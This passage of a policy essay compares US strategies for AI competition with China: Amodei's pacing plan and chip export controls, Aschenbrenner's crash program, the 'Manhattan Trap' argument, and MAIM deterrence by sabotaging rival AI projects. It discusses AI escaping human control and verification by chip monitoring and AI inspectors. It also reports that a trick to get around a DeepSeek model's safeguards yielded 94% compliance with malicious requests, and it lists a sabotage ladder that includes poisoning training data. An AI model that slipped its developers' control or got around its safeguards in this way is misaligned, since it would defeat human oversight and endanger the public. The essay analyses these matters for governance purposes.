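The lead therefore limits how long American companies can delay their AI without falling behind. Suppose that they are six months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese companies carry on as before. After a year the Americans have made six months of progress and the Chinese have made twelve, so they are level. The slowdown has delayed American AI by six months, the length of the original lead. A gentler slowdown could last longer, but the total delay by the time the Chinese caught up would still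 be six months.

Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. The present lead of several months is too short to allow that delay, but a lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough. His plan therefore relies on export controls both to hold China back and to give democracies time to slow down. This explains why, in an essay about pacing, he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

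Anthropic wants the lead to provide military security, leverage in negotiations and time for safety work, but months used for safety work no longer provide the other two. A country that uses its whole lead for safety work will be level with its rival just as AI becomes most dangerous. Amodei says a coordinated pacing strategy would not sacrifice the American lead. Without Chinese restraint, this can be true only if tighter controls lengthen the lead at least as fast as pacing shortens it.

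The American lead may allow a longer delay than it appears to, because Chinese companies learn from American models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less capable models to learn from and would slow down too. In the example above, if Chinese companies dropped to three-quarters of their former speed, they would need two years to catch up instead of one, and the six-month lead would allow a year of delay. *America First* makes a similar suggestion but calls it speculation. The effect would be smaller if Washington succeeded in stopping distillation, since Chinese companies would then depend less on American models.

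An agreement with China would remove the limit. If both countries slowed down equally, the gap between them would stay the same, and they could continue for as long as both were willing. For someone who accepts Amodei's reasoning about delay, verification is therefore a substitute for a lead, because the United States doesn't use up its lead in any month when it can verify that China is slowing down equally.

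### Reasons for a lead that do not depend on verification

Several of Amodei's reasons for wanting democracies ahead would survive even if inspectors could see everything. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in Part 2, and it is the second adjective that better inspection would do least to change. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. (He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.)

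A verified pause would address the fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first, at least while it lasted, but it would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, each year of delay means more deaths. Amodei accepts a delay of a year or two in return for safety, but an open-ended halt is harder for him to justify, even if it works well.

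The fear of repression would also largely remain even if agreements could be verified. An agreement on the pace of training would limit how capable future models become, but it wouldn't stop the police in Xinjiang from using the models they already have. A treaty to prevent that would require China to accept limits on how it governs its own people, and inspectors would have to examine its police and security services instead of its data centers. A democratic lead in AI wouldn't stop existing repression either, but Anthropic hopes it would keep the most powerful tools out of the Chinese government's hands and let democracies set the rules for how countries use AI.

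Bargaining power is a different kind of reason because it assumes that some agreement is worth having. Anthropic may be right that talks with China would go best from a large lead. A government that is far behind loses less by agreeing to a limit and gains more if the leader also holds back.

But a large lead also affects how much verification an agreement needs, in two opposing ways. A country that is two years behind takes longer to break out than one that is six months behind, so inspectors have more time to catch it. However, a country that expects to gain little from keeping an agreement has more reason to cheat, as in Gan's model of a pause. The United States would do best to negotiate while it is ahead and offer China a large enough share of the benefits to keep the agreement.

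Anthropic's remaining reason is safety. It says that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. A comfortable lead would ease that pressure, but so would an agreement that each side could check, so this is the weakest reason for a lead if verification works. A lead also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it well. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told a House committee in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because the United States also had to get safety right.

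### What critics say

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that a "lead" in AI can mean several things. One country can have the best model while the other has better robots, more factories or more AI in everyday use, and the best model can change from one month to the next. The lead that matters is a specific difference in what each side can do to the other, such as one side's ability to launch a cyberattack that the other can't detect or repair. To build drones, a country needs minerals, factories, energy and trained people as well as a model that scores well on tests.

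Anthropic agrees with part of this. It says the competition has four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic changes that follow. It also says that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. But it argues that intelligence matters most, because better AI speeds up work on everything else, from chips to materials. That is a reasonable bet if AI is about to automate research, but it doesn't establish how many months of lead a country needs to be safe, or at what point a rival's lead becomes dangerous. Bauschard is right that the September essay skips some steps between a Chinese lead and the military domination of democracies, for example with AI-driven drones.

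Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when discussing China, that AI will obey whichever government owns it. Amodei can answer that both dangers are possible and that he mentions both. He says Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and would threaten democracies even if they kept control. The objection is stronger against the United States hurrying to gain a lead. If nobody can control the technology, a lead is useful only because it gives the country time to slow down.

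The most serious practical worry is how China would react. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic predicts that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. Both could be right about different periods. China may be afraid to attack once it has fallen far behind, but a strategy of widening the lead first has to get through a period when China may be tempted to act while it still can.

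Chinese officials have not welcomed the plan. The Foreign Ministry called Amodei's warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), and Stan reports similar criticism from the commerce ministry. Some Chinese researchers see the contest much as Amodei does, with the roles reversed. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that slacking off would achieve nothing because other companies would develop their models anyway, and that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

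None of this proves that China would refuse to negotiate, and the two governments have since moved to set up a hotline for AI incidents. But it shows a drawback of asking for restraint and tighter chip controls together. Under Amodei's proposal, the US would slow its AI program but stay ahead, and it would keep the chip controls, which Beijing would obviously want eased. China's main gain would be a lower risk of disaster, so it would have to take that risk very seriously to agree.

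Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence for his claim that Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Anthropic's paper on 2028 does give some, reporting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

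These figures support the claim that Chinese companies take fewer precautions, but they mostly concern misuse by customers. They provide little evidence of how carefully Chinese companies guard against losing control of their systems, and less of whether the government would keep an agreement. Anthropic itself says that growing numbers of Chinese researchers worry about safety. The comparison may also overstate how careful American companies are. Amodei's main example of dangerous AI behavior comes from OpenAI, and he admits that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

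Other critics think the plan gives away too much, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei's main answer is the limit on slowing down. In December, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarized Part 2's reply that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, and notes that Amodei backs three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The reply is persuasive for a delay of a few months, but for the year or two that Amodei hopes for, it depends on controls that don't yet exist or on Chinese restraint.

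Anthropic also has money at stake. Karpf argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and observes that Amodei's concern about the risks hasn't led him to delay Anthropic's public offering. Shultz regards distillation as a commercial problem that Amodei has presented as a threat to national security. It can be both, because if the American lead matters to security, so does anything that shortens it. Some of what Amodei asks for, such as evaluators and speed limits, would constrain his own company. But tighter controls on Chinese competitors would help Anthropic whether or not the strategy is sound, which is a good reason to want an independent estimate of how much time those controls would gain.

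## A government crash program to build superintelligence

People who doubt that AI companies will restrain themselves or keep their secrets may want the government to take over AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of a crash program, rejects a treaty because he thinks a country could too easily break out of it. But he also expects the United States to offer China a deal once it is clearly ahead, so his objection is mostly about when to negotiate.

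### Aschenbrenner's argument

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) starts from a forecast that AI will soon be able to do AI research. Hundreds of millions of copies could then make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year, and human-level AI would quickly become superintelligence. Superintelligent systems would also speed up weapons research, making a century of military progress in less than a decade.

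Aschenbrenner models what follows on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved fast enough. He doesn't expect nuclear weapons to protect the weaker side, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles. James Fearon's doubts about disarming a well-prepared nuclear power apply to this step, on which the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument depends.

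Aschenbrenner then predicts that the state will take control of AI development. He thinks China has a clear way to compete, by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He argues that a startup couldn't keep out determined Chinese spies, and that no government would leave such a powerful weapon to a chief executive. He expects Washington to change its mind abruptly, as it did in March 2020, when Congress went from near indifference about Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP on it within weeks. The government could bring the laboratories into a joint venture without nationalizing them, and deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing.

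He argues that an arms control agreement is unstable if it leaves countries with very few weapons, or if the technology is changing fast, because one country could start a crash program and overtake the others. He thinks the nuclear agreements of the 1980s did not have this problem, but that a world without nuclear weapons would, as would a world that had agreed to limit AI.

### A deal later, from a clear lead

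Aschenbrenner claims that arms control would be unstable "if the race is tight", and "at least in the early phase around superintelligence". Both conditions may be temporary. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He would make a similar offer to a wider group of countries, which would give up their own superintelligence projects. His models include the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear plants around the world.

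So his plan ends with an agreement that needs verification, because the United States would have to know that China wasn't secretly building superintelligence after promising not to. That fits with his dismissal of a treaty now, since a large lead gives inspectors more time to catch cheating. By the same reasoning, faster inspection would let the two countries make a deal while the American lead was still small, after less racing.

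The offer works only if China can see that it has lost, yet the American program would be hiding its work from China. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be strong enough to break it without consequence. Aschenbrenner answers that China would have no better option. But he also warns that rivals will have a big incentive to disable the leader's data centers before its lead becomes permanent. A Chinese government that doubted the American promise might attack while it still could.

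The lead is also meant to allow time for safety. A program two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure it could control its AI, but one only two months ahead would have to keep going. As in Amodei's plan, though, any time used for safety would no longer be available for bargaining.

### What the Commission recommended

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners listed this first among the ten recommendations they considered most important. They defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which sounds more like superintelligence.

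The Commission proposed giving the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed a "DX rating", a Defense Department priority that obliges suppliers to fill the program's orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

The recommendation doesn't mention verification or explain why an agreement with China would fail. The chapter it comes from, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), opens by arguing more generally that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power, especially where there is an advantage in being first. Its key findings are that the United States led in AI models and computing power and that China was pursuing many efforts to develop advanced models, but they don't mention a Chinese crash program for AGI. A journalist who writes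 The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare", which is a fair description of the case for racing, as distinct from the case for staying ahead.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the program, gave his reasons to Axios (2025) after DeepSeek's success. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. This is close to a claim about verification, because if the United States can't tell how far China has got, it will also struggle to tell whether China is keeping a promise to stop. Kuiken used the point to argue for starting early, but it could equally support an agreement with inspections, from which the United States would learn things its intelligence agencies can't find out.

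Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken agreed that there were risks, but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His comparison leaves out a third outcome, in which neither government builds it, and an agreement would aim for that outcome.

### What Gladstone AI found

The most detailed study of how a crash program might work is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published by Gladstone AI, a consultancy on AI and national security. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. They concluded that China had almost certainly infiltrated every leading American laboratory. They argue that the United States has no real lead to lose until the laboratories are secure, because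 China can copy whatever the laboratories discover.

The buildings are vulnerable too. Former special forces soldiers toured a large data center and described an attack, costing less than $30,000, that could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months. That weakness would be cheap to fix, but others wouldn't be. Many essential electrical components come from China, which could tamper with them or delay deliveries. Several teams were studying whether existing data centers could reach the necessary level of security, and their preliminary answer was no, so the program would need new ones. (Most of the interviewees are anonymous and the published text has many redactions, so outsiders can't check much of this.)

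Because of these findings, Harris and Harris would have the government delay China's progress and secure American research before trying to speed that research up. Otherwise, they say, faster American progress could help China at least as much as the United States. The Commission mainly recommended money and priority for building AGI, which in their view would come too early.

Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the program would use too much energy to hide from China. Splitting it between several sites wouldn't help much, because spies could attack the links between them. Harris and Harris treat this as a problem for the United States, but it also helps the case for verification. If China would certainly notice an American cluster of this size, the United States should have a good chance of noticing a Chinese one, although it would still need another way to find out what the chips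 were doing.

They are pessimistic about an agreement. None of the national security professionals they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They cite Russia's breach of the INF Treaty and China's refusal to discuss its growing nuclear arsenal as reasons for distrust. They would accept only an agreement that needed no trust, enforced by technology such as tamper-proof monitoring on chips and the ability to shut the chips down remotely. In April 2025 they thought these tools were "years away".

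But they also want the crash program to help develop the monitoring tools, and they think advanced AI could greatly speed up that work. Like Aschenbrenner, they object to an agreement now but leave room for one later. Because they are waiting for these tools rather than for the clear lead he wants, a breakthrough in monitoring would answer more of their objection than of his. The strict secrecy they recommend would make it harder to let inspectors in.

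Harris and Harris say the project should be able to halt if the technology looks too hard to control. They have a strong reason to want this option, because the alignment researchers they interviewed typically put the chance of losing control of superintelligence between 10% and 80%. They add that better intelligence about Chinese progress might let the United States choose not to build superintelligence at all, a choice it lacks today.

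### What the government has set up

The nearest thing to a Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the order describes the mission as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But the Department of Energy (2025), which leads the mission, describes a different purpose, which is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

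The order calls for AI models trained on federal scientific data and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research (Federal Register, 2025). Tech Policy Press lists six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The department is to build a shared computing platform that includes the supercomputers at its national laboratories, with companies and universities as partners.

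Aschenbrenner wanted one secure project to build superintelligence, and the Commission wanted Congress to pay for a race to AGI. The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up science. It didn't merge the leading AI companies, which are still separate and competing in December 2026. The executive order that created the mission can't appropriate money, so the mission depends on Congress for funding.

The mission could still become the basis for something larger. Harris and Harris thought that if one department had to oversee a superintelligence project, it would probably be the Department of Energy, because of its experience with supercomputers and nuclear security. Most of the officials and specialists they interviewed doubted that any department could run one well from day to day. Aschenbrenner's forecast was for 2027 or 2028, so it hasn't yet been proved wrong.

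### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions that make racing look necessary and argue that the same assumptions make it self-defeating. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. Governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.
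3. A government that saw a rival getting close would therefore have reason to sabotage or attack the rival's project.
4. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it.
5. Whoever commanded such an AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so even a successful American project could end American democracy.
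6. Each government should therefore prefer a world in which nobody races.

The people who want to race hold the first two premises themselves. Someone who rejects the first avoids the trap but has much less reason to want a crash program.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without provoking an attack, and each has a problem. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no one to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but the project would be too big to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close, leaving no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the United States can't pull ahead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

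The premise about control is less secure. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. They argue only that it would be terrible, and that it is more likely if progress is as fast as the racers expect. Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could escape control but calls the risk manageable, and a government that agreed with him might still think superintelligence worth the risk.

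### Does the argument need verification?

Katzke and Futerman suggest an agreement may need very little verification. If both governments would rather hold back, and each knows the other is rational, neither has a reason to cheat. Inspections might serve mainly to get the agreement started, and trust would grow as both sides kept to it.

But an example in their own paper shows that a government can see the danger and still build superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, with equally bad results. It will then choose to build. To change its mind, it would need evidence that brought the 20% below 10%, and verification is one way to supply that evidence.

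The paper also gives illustrative payoffs for racing and holding back. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the probability that the rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). With these payoffs, a government does at least as well by holding back if it thinks there is at least a 1/9 chance (about 11%) that its rival will do the same.

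That threshold is very low, and it depends heavily on the payoffs, as the other rows of the table show.

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's numbers | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Winning is almost as good as peace | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Being left behind is a disaster | 10 | 2 | 1 | −100 | 93% |
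| Racing is almost as disastrous | 10 | 2 | −99 | −100 | 11% |

The third row is the best reply to the paper. If superintelligence is decisive, a country that holds back while its rival races will end up at the rival's mercy. Katzke and Futerman themselves say governments regard this as the worst possible outcome. A government could agree with them that mutual restraint is best, have no wish to cheat, and still demand to be 93% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself.

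They could answer with the fourth row. If a race would probably end in war or an AI that nobody controls, then racing offers little protection against disaster, and a government has little to lose by trusting its rival. The disagreement is about how much safer racing is than being left behind. Someone who thinks the United States would probably win the race and keep control will therefore need much stronger verification than someone who thinks everyone would lose.

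Each government also has to know what the other believes. If American leaders feared the race but suspected that Chinese leaders didn't, they would be right to worry about cheating. Inspectors can check whether China is training large models, even though they can't check what Xi Jinping thinks about AI. Verification is most valuable when each government sees the danger but isn't sure that the other does.

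Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that verification would be good enough, because satellites could detect the data centers. Countries could protect military secrets by keeping training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. But they concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed to train superintelligence.

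### The first Manhattan Project

The original Manhattan Project was also a race against a feared rival. Two German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had excellent physicists and, after it took over Czechoslovakia, uranium mines. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The United States responded slowly at first. Aschenbrenner notes that the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for research, and that the full-scale effort began in December 1941, months after British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible.

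Germany never made a comparable effort. In 1942 its leaders decided against an industrial program to build a bomb, and the research continued on a small scale. The Allies didn't know this, though British intelligence officers suspected it by early 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer evidence. He had already set up the Alsos mission to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out what German scientists had done.

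In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg, where its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, went through the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to having one. The following April the mission found Germany's last experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction.

The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. Klaus Fuchs, another physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was nearly a copy of an American design.

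Supporters of a crash program can fairly say that the Allies were right to race. Nobody in 1942 could have assured them that Germany wasn't building a bomb, and assuming it wasn't would have been a terrible risk. Fuchs's spying also supports what Harris and Harris say about security, since through it the Manhattan Project shortened the path to a bomb for the Soviet Union, which the project wasn't racing against.

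Events after Strasbourg fit Katzke and Futerman's argument less well. In a trust dilemma, a government stops racing when it learns that its rival isn't racing. The American government learned that Germany wasn't and kept going, because it had found other uses for the bomb, first against Japan and then as a source of power over the Soviet Union. It preferred being the only country with the bomb to a world without one, as governments do in a prisoner's dilemma.

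The comparison is imperfect, because the bomb couldn't escape from the people who built it. A government that feared its own superintelligence would have a reason for stopping that Roosevelt and Truman didn't have. But the evidence from Strasbourg came late, when the project had built most of its enormous plants and was less than a year from success. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only at a similar point, when the United States was sure to win.

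## Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

A government that starts a crash program must get through a period when its rivals can see what it is building and can still stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes using this vulnerability to deter such programs. It calls the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

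### Why and how a state would sabotage its rival

Suppose China learns that an American laboratory is about to let AI systems take over its research. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would be in danger whether or not the Americans kept control of the AI, and American officials watching a Chinese laboratory would reason the same way.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, argues that American promises of good behavior wouldn't help much, because they would do nothing about a loss of control. For that reason, it argues, even America's allies would be alarmed.

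A state that decides to interfere has several options. *Superintelligence Strategy* arranges them as a ladder, from the least provocative to the most:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read developers' messages and find out which projects to target. The paper says that at most companies this would take only one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders corrupt the training data or the model, or make chips fail more often.
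3. **Overt cyberattack.** Hackers delete code or disrupt a data center's cooling or power.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons hit data centers or the power plants that supply them.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program. This kind of attack would be easy to hide in AI training, because training runs often disappoint for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They say they are describing what states will have reason to do, not calling for attacks of any kind.

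### Whether MAIM already exists

The paper calls MAIM "the default regime", meaning that it arises without anyone setting it up. Data centers above ground have no defense against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site before it opened. On this view, governments only need to recognize the situation they are in and don't need to negotiate a treaty.

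The paper's appendix is more cautious, saying the dynamic "may soon exist", and *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors, predicts that it will become the default. The difference matters because vulnerability alone doesn't deter anyone. A company may know that a missile could destroy its data center and never consider that a government might fire one.

There is little sign that governments think this way. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, writes that neither side seems to fear an approaching moment of defeat. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely is as important as having the best model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum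 and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's September 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" As of December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have publicly endorsed or rejected MAIM.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has tried to estimate how likely the prediction is to come true. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks it into three premises:

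- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If so, China will use sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If China does that, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. They are one person's judgments, but they show that the uncertainty lies in what governments will believe and dare to do. Knowing more about how easily a data center breaks would not settle any of them.

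### Four conditions for deterrence

For the threat to work, a state has to know when a rival's project is close to the threshold for sabotage, be able to disable it, and convince the rival that it would. It also has to refrain from sabotage below that threshold, or the rival has no reason to stay below it. Nuclear deterrence meets all four conditions more easily.

A nuclear attack is hard to miss, and a country with missiles on hidden submarines can wait until after an attack to respond. Under MAIM, a government must judge how close a foreign laboratory is to a breakthrough and act before it happens. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

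Unlike nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's weapons surviving an attack, MAIM depends on each side's AI projects remaining easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent, because it limited missile defenses so that each superpower stayed exposed to the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that governments can improve their ability to monitor and sabotage rival projects if either ability is too weak for stability.

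This puts MAIM at odds with the other two strategies, which need American laboratories to keep Chinese spies out. Delaney points out that someone who prefers MAIM should not want those laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Hendrycks and colleagues want them secure against terrorists, so the laboratories would need defenses that stop a terrorist group but not Chinese intelligence. Very good cybersecurity might also make MAIM more violent instead of ending it. If hackers could no longer get in, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and *Against racing to AGI* calls this a "dangerously unstable situation".

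Whether a rival believes the threat depends on which step of the ladder it involves. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology companies and prepare cyberattacks, so a threat to do the same to an AI project is easy to believe. A threat to launch missiles at American soil is harder to believe. In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM, China would have to threaten to strike a nuclear power first, because of research. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

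The fourth condition, that a country won't be attacked if it holds back, gets the least attention, though MAIM can't work without it. A country that launches no missiles can usually expect none in return. But outsiders can't easily tell dangerous training from ordinary AI services, so a country could avoid dangerous training and still be attacked.

The formula for deterring a cheat shows what such mistakes do. As before, G is what a country gains if its bid succeeds and L is what it loses if rivals stop it. Let p be the chance that they stop it in time. Now let r be the chance that they attack a country that is holding back, and suppose that it loses L too. A bid is then worth (1 − p)G − pL, and holding back is worth −rL. Holding back is at least as good when

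p ≥ (G + rL) / (G + L)

If G is 9 and L is 6, rivals that never attack a country that holds back need a 60% chance of stopping a bid in order to deter it. If they attack such countries half the time, they need an 80% chance. If they are as likely to attack a country that holds back as one that makes a bid, they can deter a bid only if they are certain to stop it.

Rivals have a reason to sabotage a project even when they doubt that it is a real bid for superintelligence. Suppose a rival would lose D if the bid succeeded and W if it carried out sabotage, and that sabotage works. Sabotage is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the bid is real exceeds W/D. If D is 100 and W is 1 for a quiet cyberattack, a suspicion of just over 1% is enough. If W is 50 for a missile strike, the suspicion must exceed 50%. So a government that believes superintelligence would be decisive can credibly threaten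 sabotage, but it can't easily promise restraint. Better evidence would help, because if an inspection lowered the government's suspicion from 5% to 0.5%, the cyberattack would no longer be worthwhile.

### What the authors say about verification

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because of verification problems, but they also expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force. MAIM provides that threat, and states would at first rely on espionage for information. Because spying needs no one's consent, Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence can begin before any agreement.

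The paper says the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they "need not rely on espionage alone" in deciding whether to attack. The inspectors' main job would be to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, as the fourth condition requires. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments. The paper also suggests switches that would let several countries shut down a project together.

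Another of its proposals is for AI systems to act as inspectors. An AI would examine a data center's code and commands on site and report only whether the site was creating a dangerous new model. Unlike human inspectors, who can't forget what they have seen, an AI inspector might reveal nothing beyond its verdict. The paper cites Coe and Vaynman here and calls the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible". The inspector would do for AI what the missile sensor at Votkinsk was meant to do for missiles.

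Hendrycks and Khoja state the position most clearly. They write that the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". They treat verification as unnecessary at first but valuable later, never call it impossible, and describe research since March 2025 as early but promising. They doubt that governments will hurry to develop verification tools without a strong reason, and they think fear of sabotage would provide one.

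David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that using the threat of sabotage to get inspections is circular. A government can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see. It needs inspections to see them, but it can get inspections only by making a credible threat. Abecassis sees one way out, which is to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI until the rival lets inspectors in. States tend to resist that kind of blackmail, and the results of coerced inspections would need careful checking.

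Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that deterrence can start with spying and move to verification later. That avoids the circularity only if the spying is good enough to make the early threats credible. Delaney expects the stability of a lasting standoff to depend "crucially on verification", because a country that can't tell whether its rival is complying will be tempted to cheat first.

### Objections about red lines and speed

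Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter fully autonomous AI research by large fleets of AI systems, so that is their red line, the act that triggers the threatened response. Abecassis doubts that a foreign government could tell when a laboratory had crossed it. AI takes over research gradually, so a country can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A model that is better at programming will also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended it. Even developers can't predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training.

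Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague deterrent can still work. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Governments can also clarify their limits through regular talks, and if talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

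The power grid is a poor comparison, though. Blacking out a country is a deliberate and quick act, while laboratories hand over research to AI gradually, as Amodei's account of the acceleration in 2026 suggests. A vague limit might still discourage an openly announced push for superintelligence, but it would do much less to discourage ordinary commercial progress that leads to the same result.

Deterrence also depends on how fast AI progresses. Abecassis says rivals would have to react by about the time AI can do research autonomously, because progress after that could be too fast for them to notice and disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have superintelligence arriving months to years after that point, which leaves plenty of time for sabotage. Delaney thinks MAIM works best at an intermediate speed. If progress is too fast, rivals miss it, and if it is too slow, the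 leader may never gain a decisive advantage, so rivals have no reason to attack.

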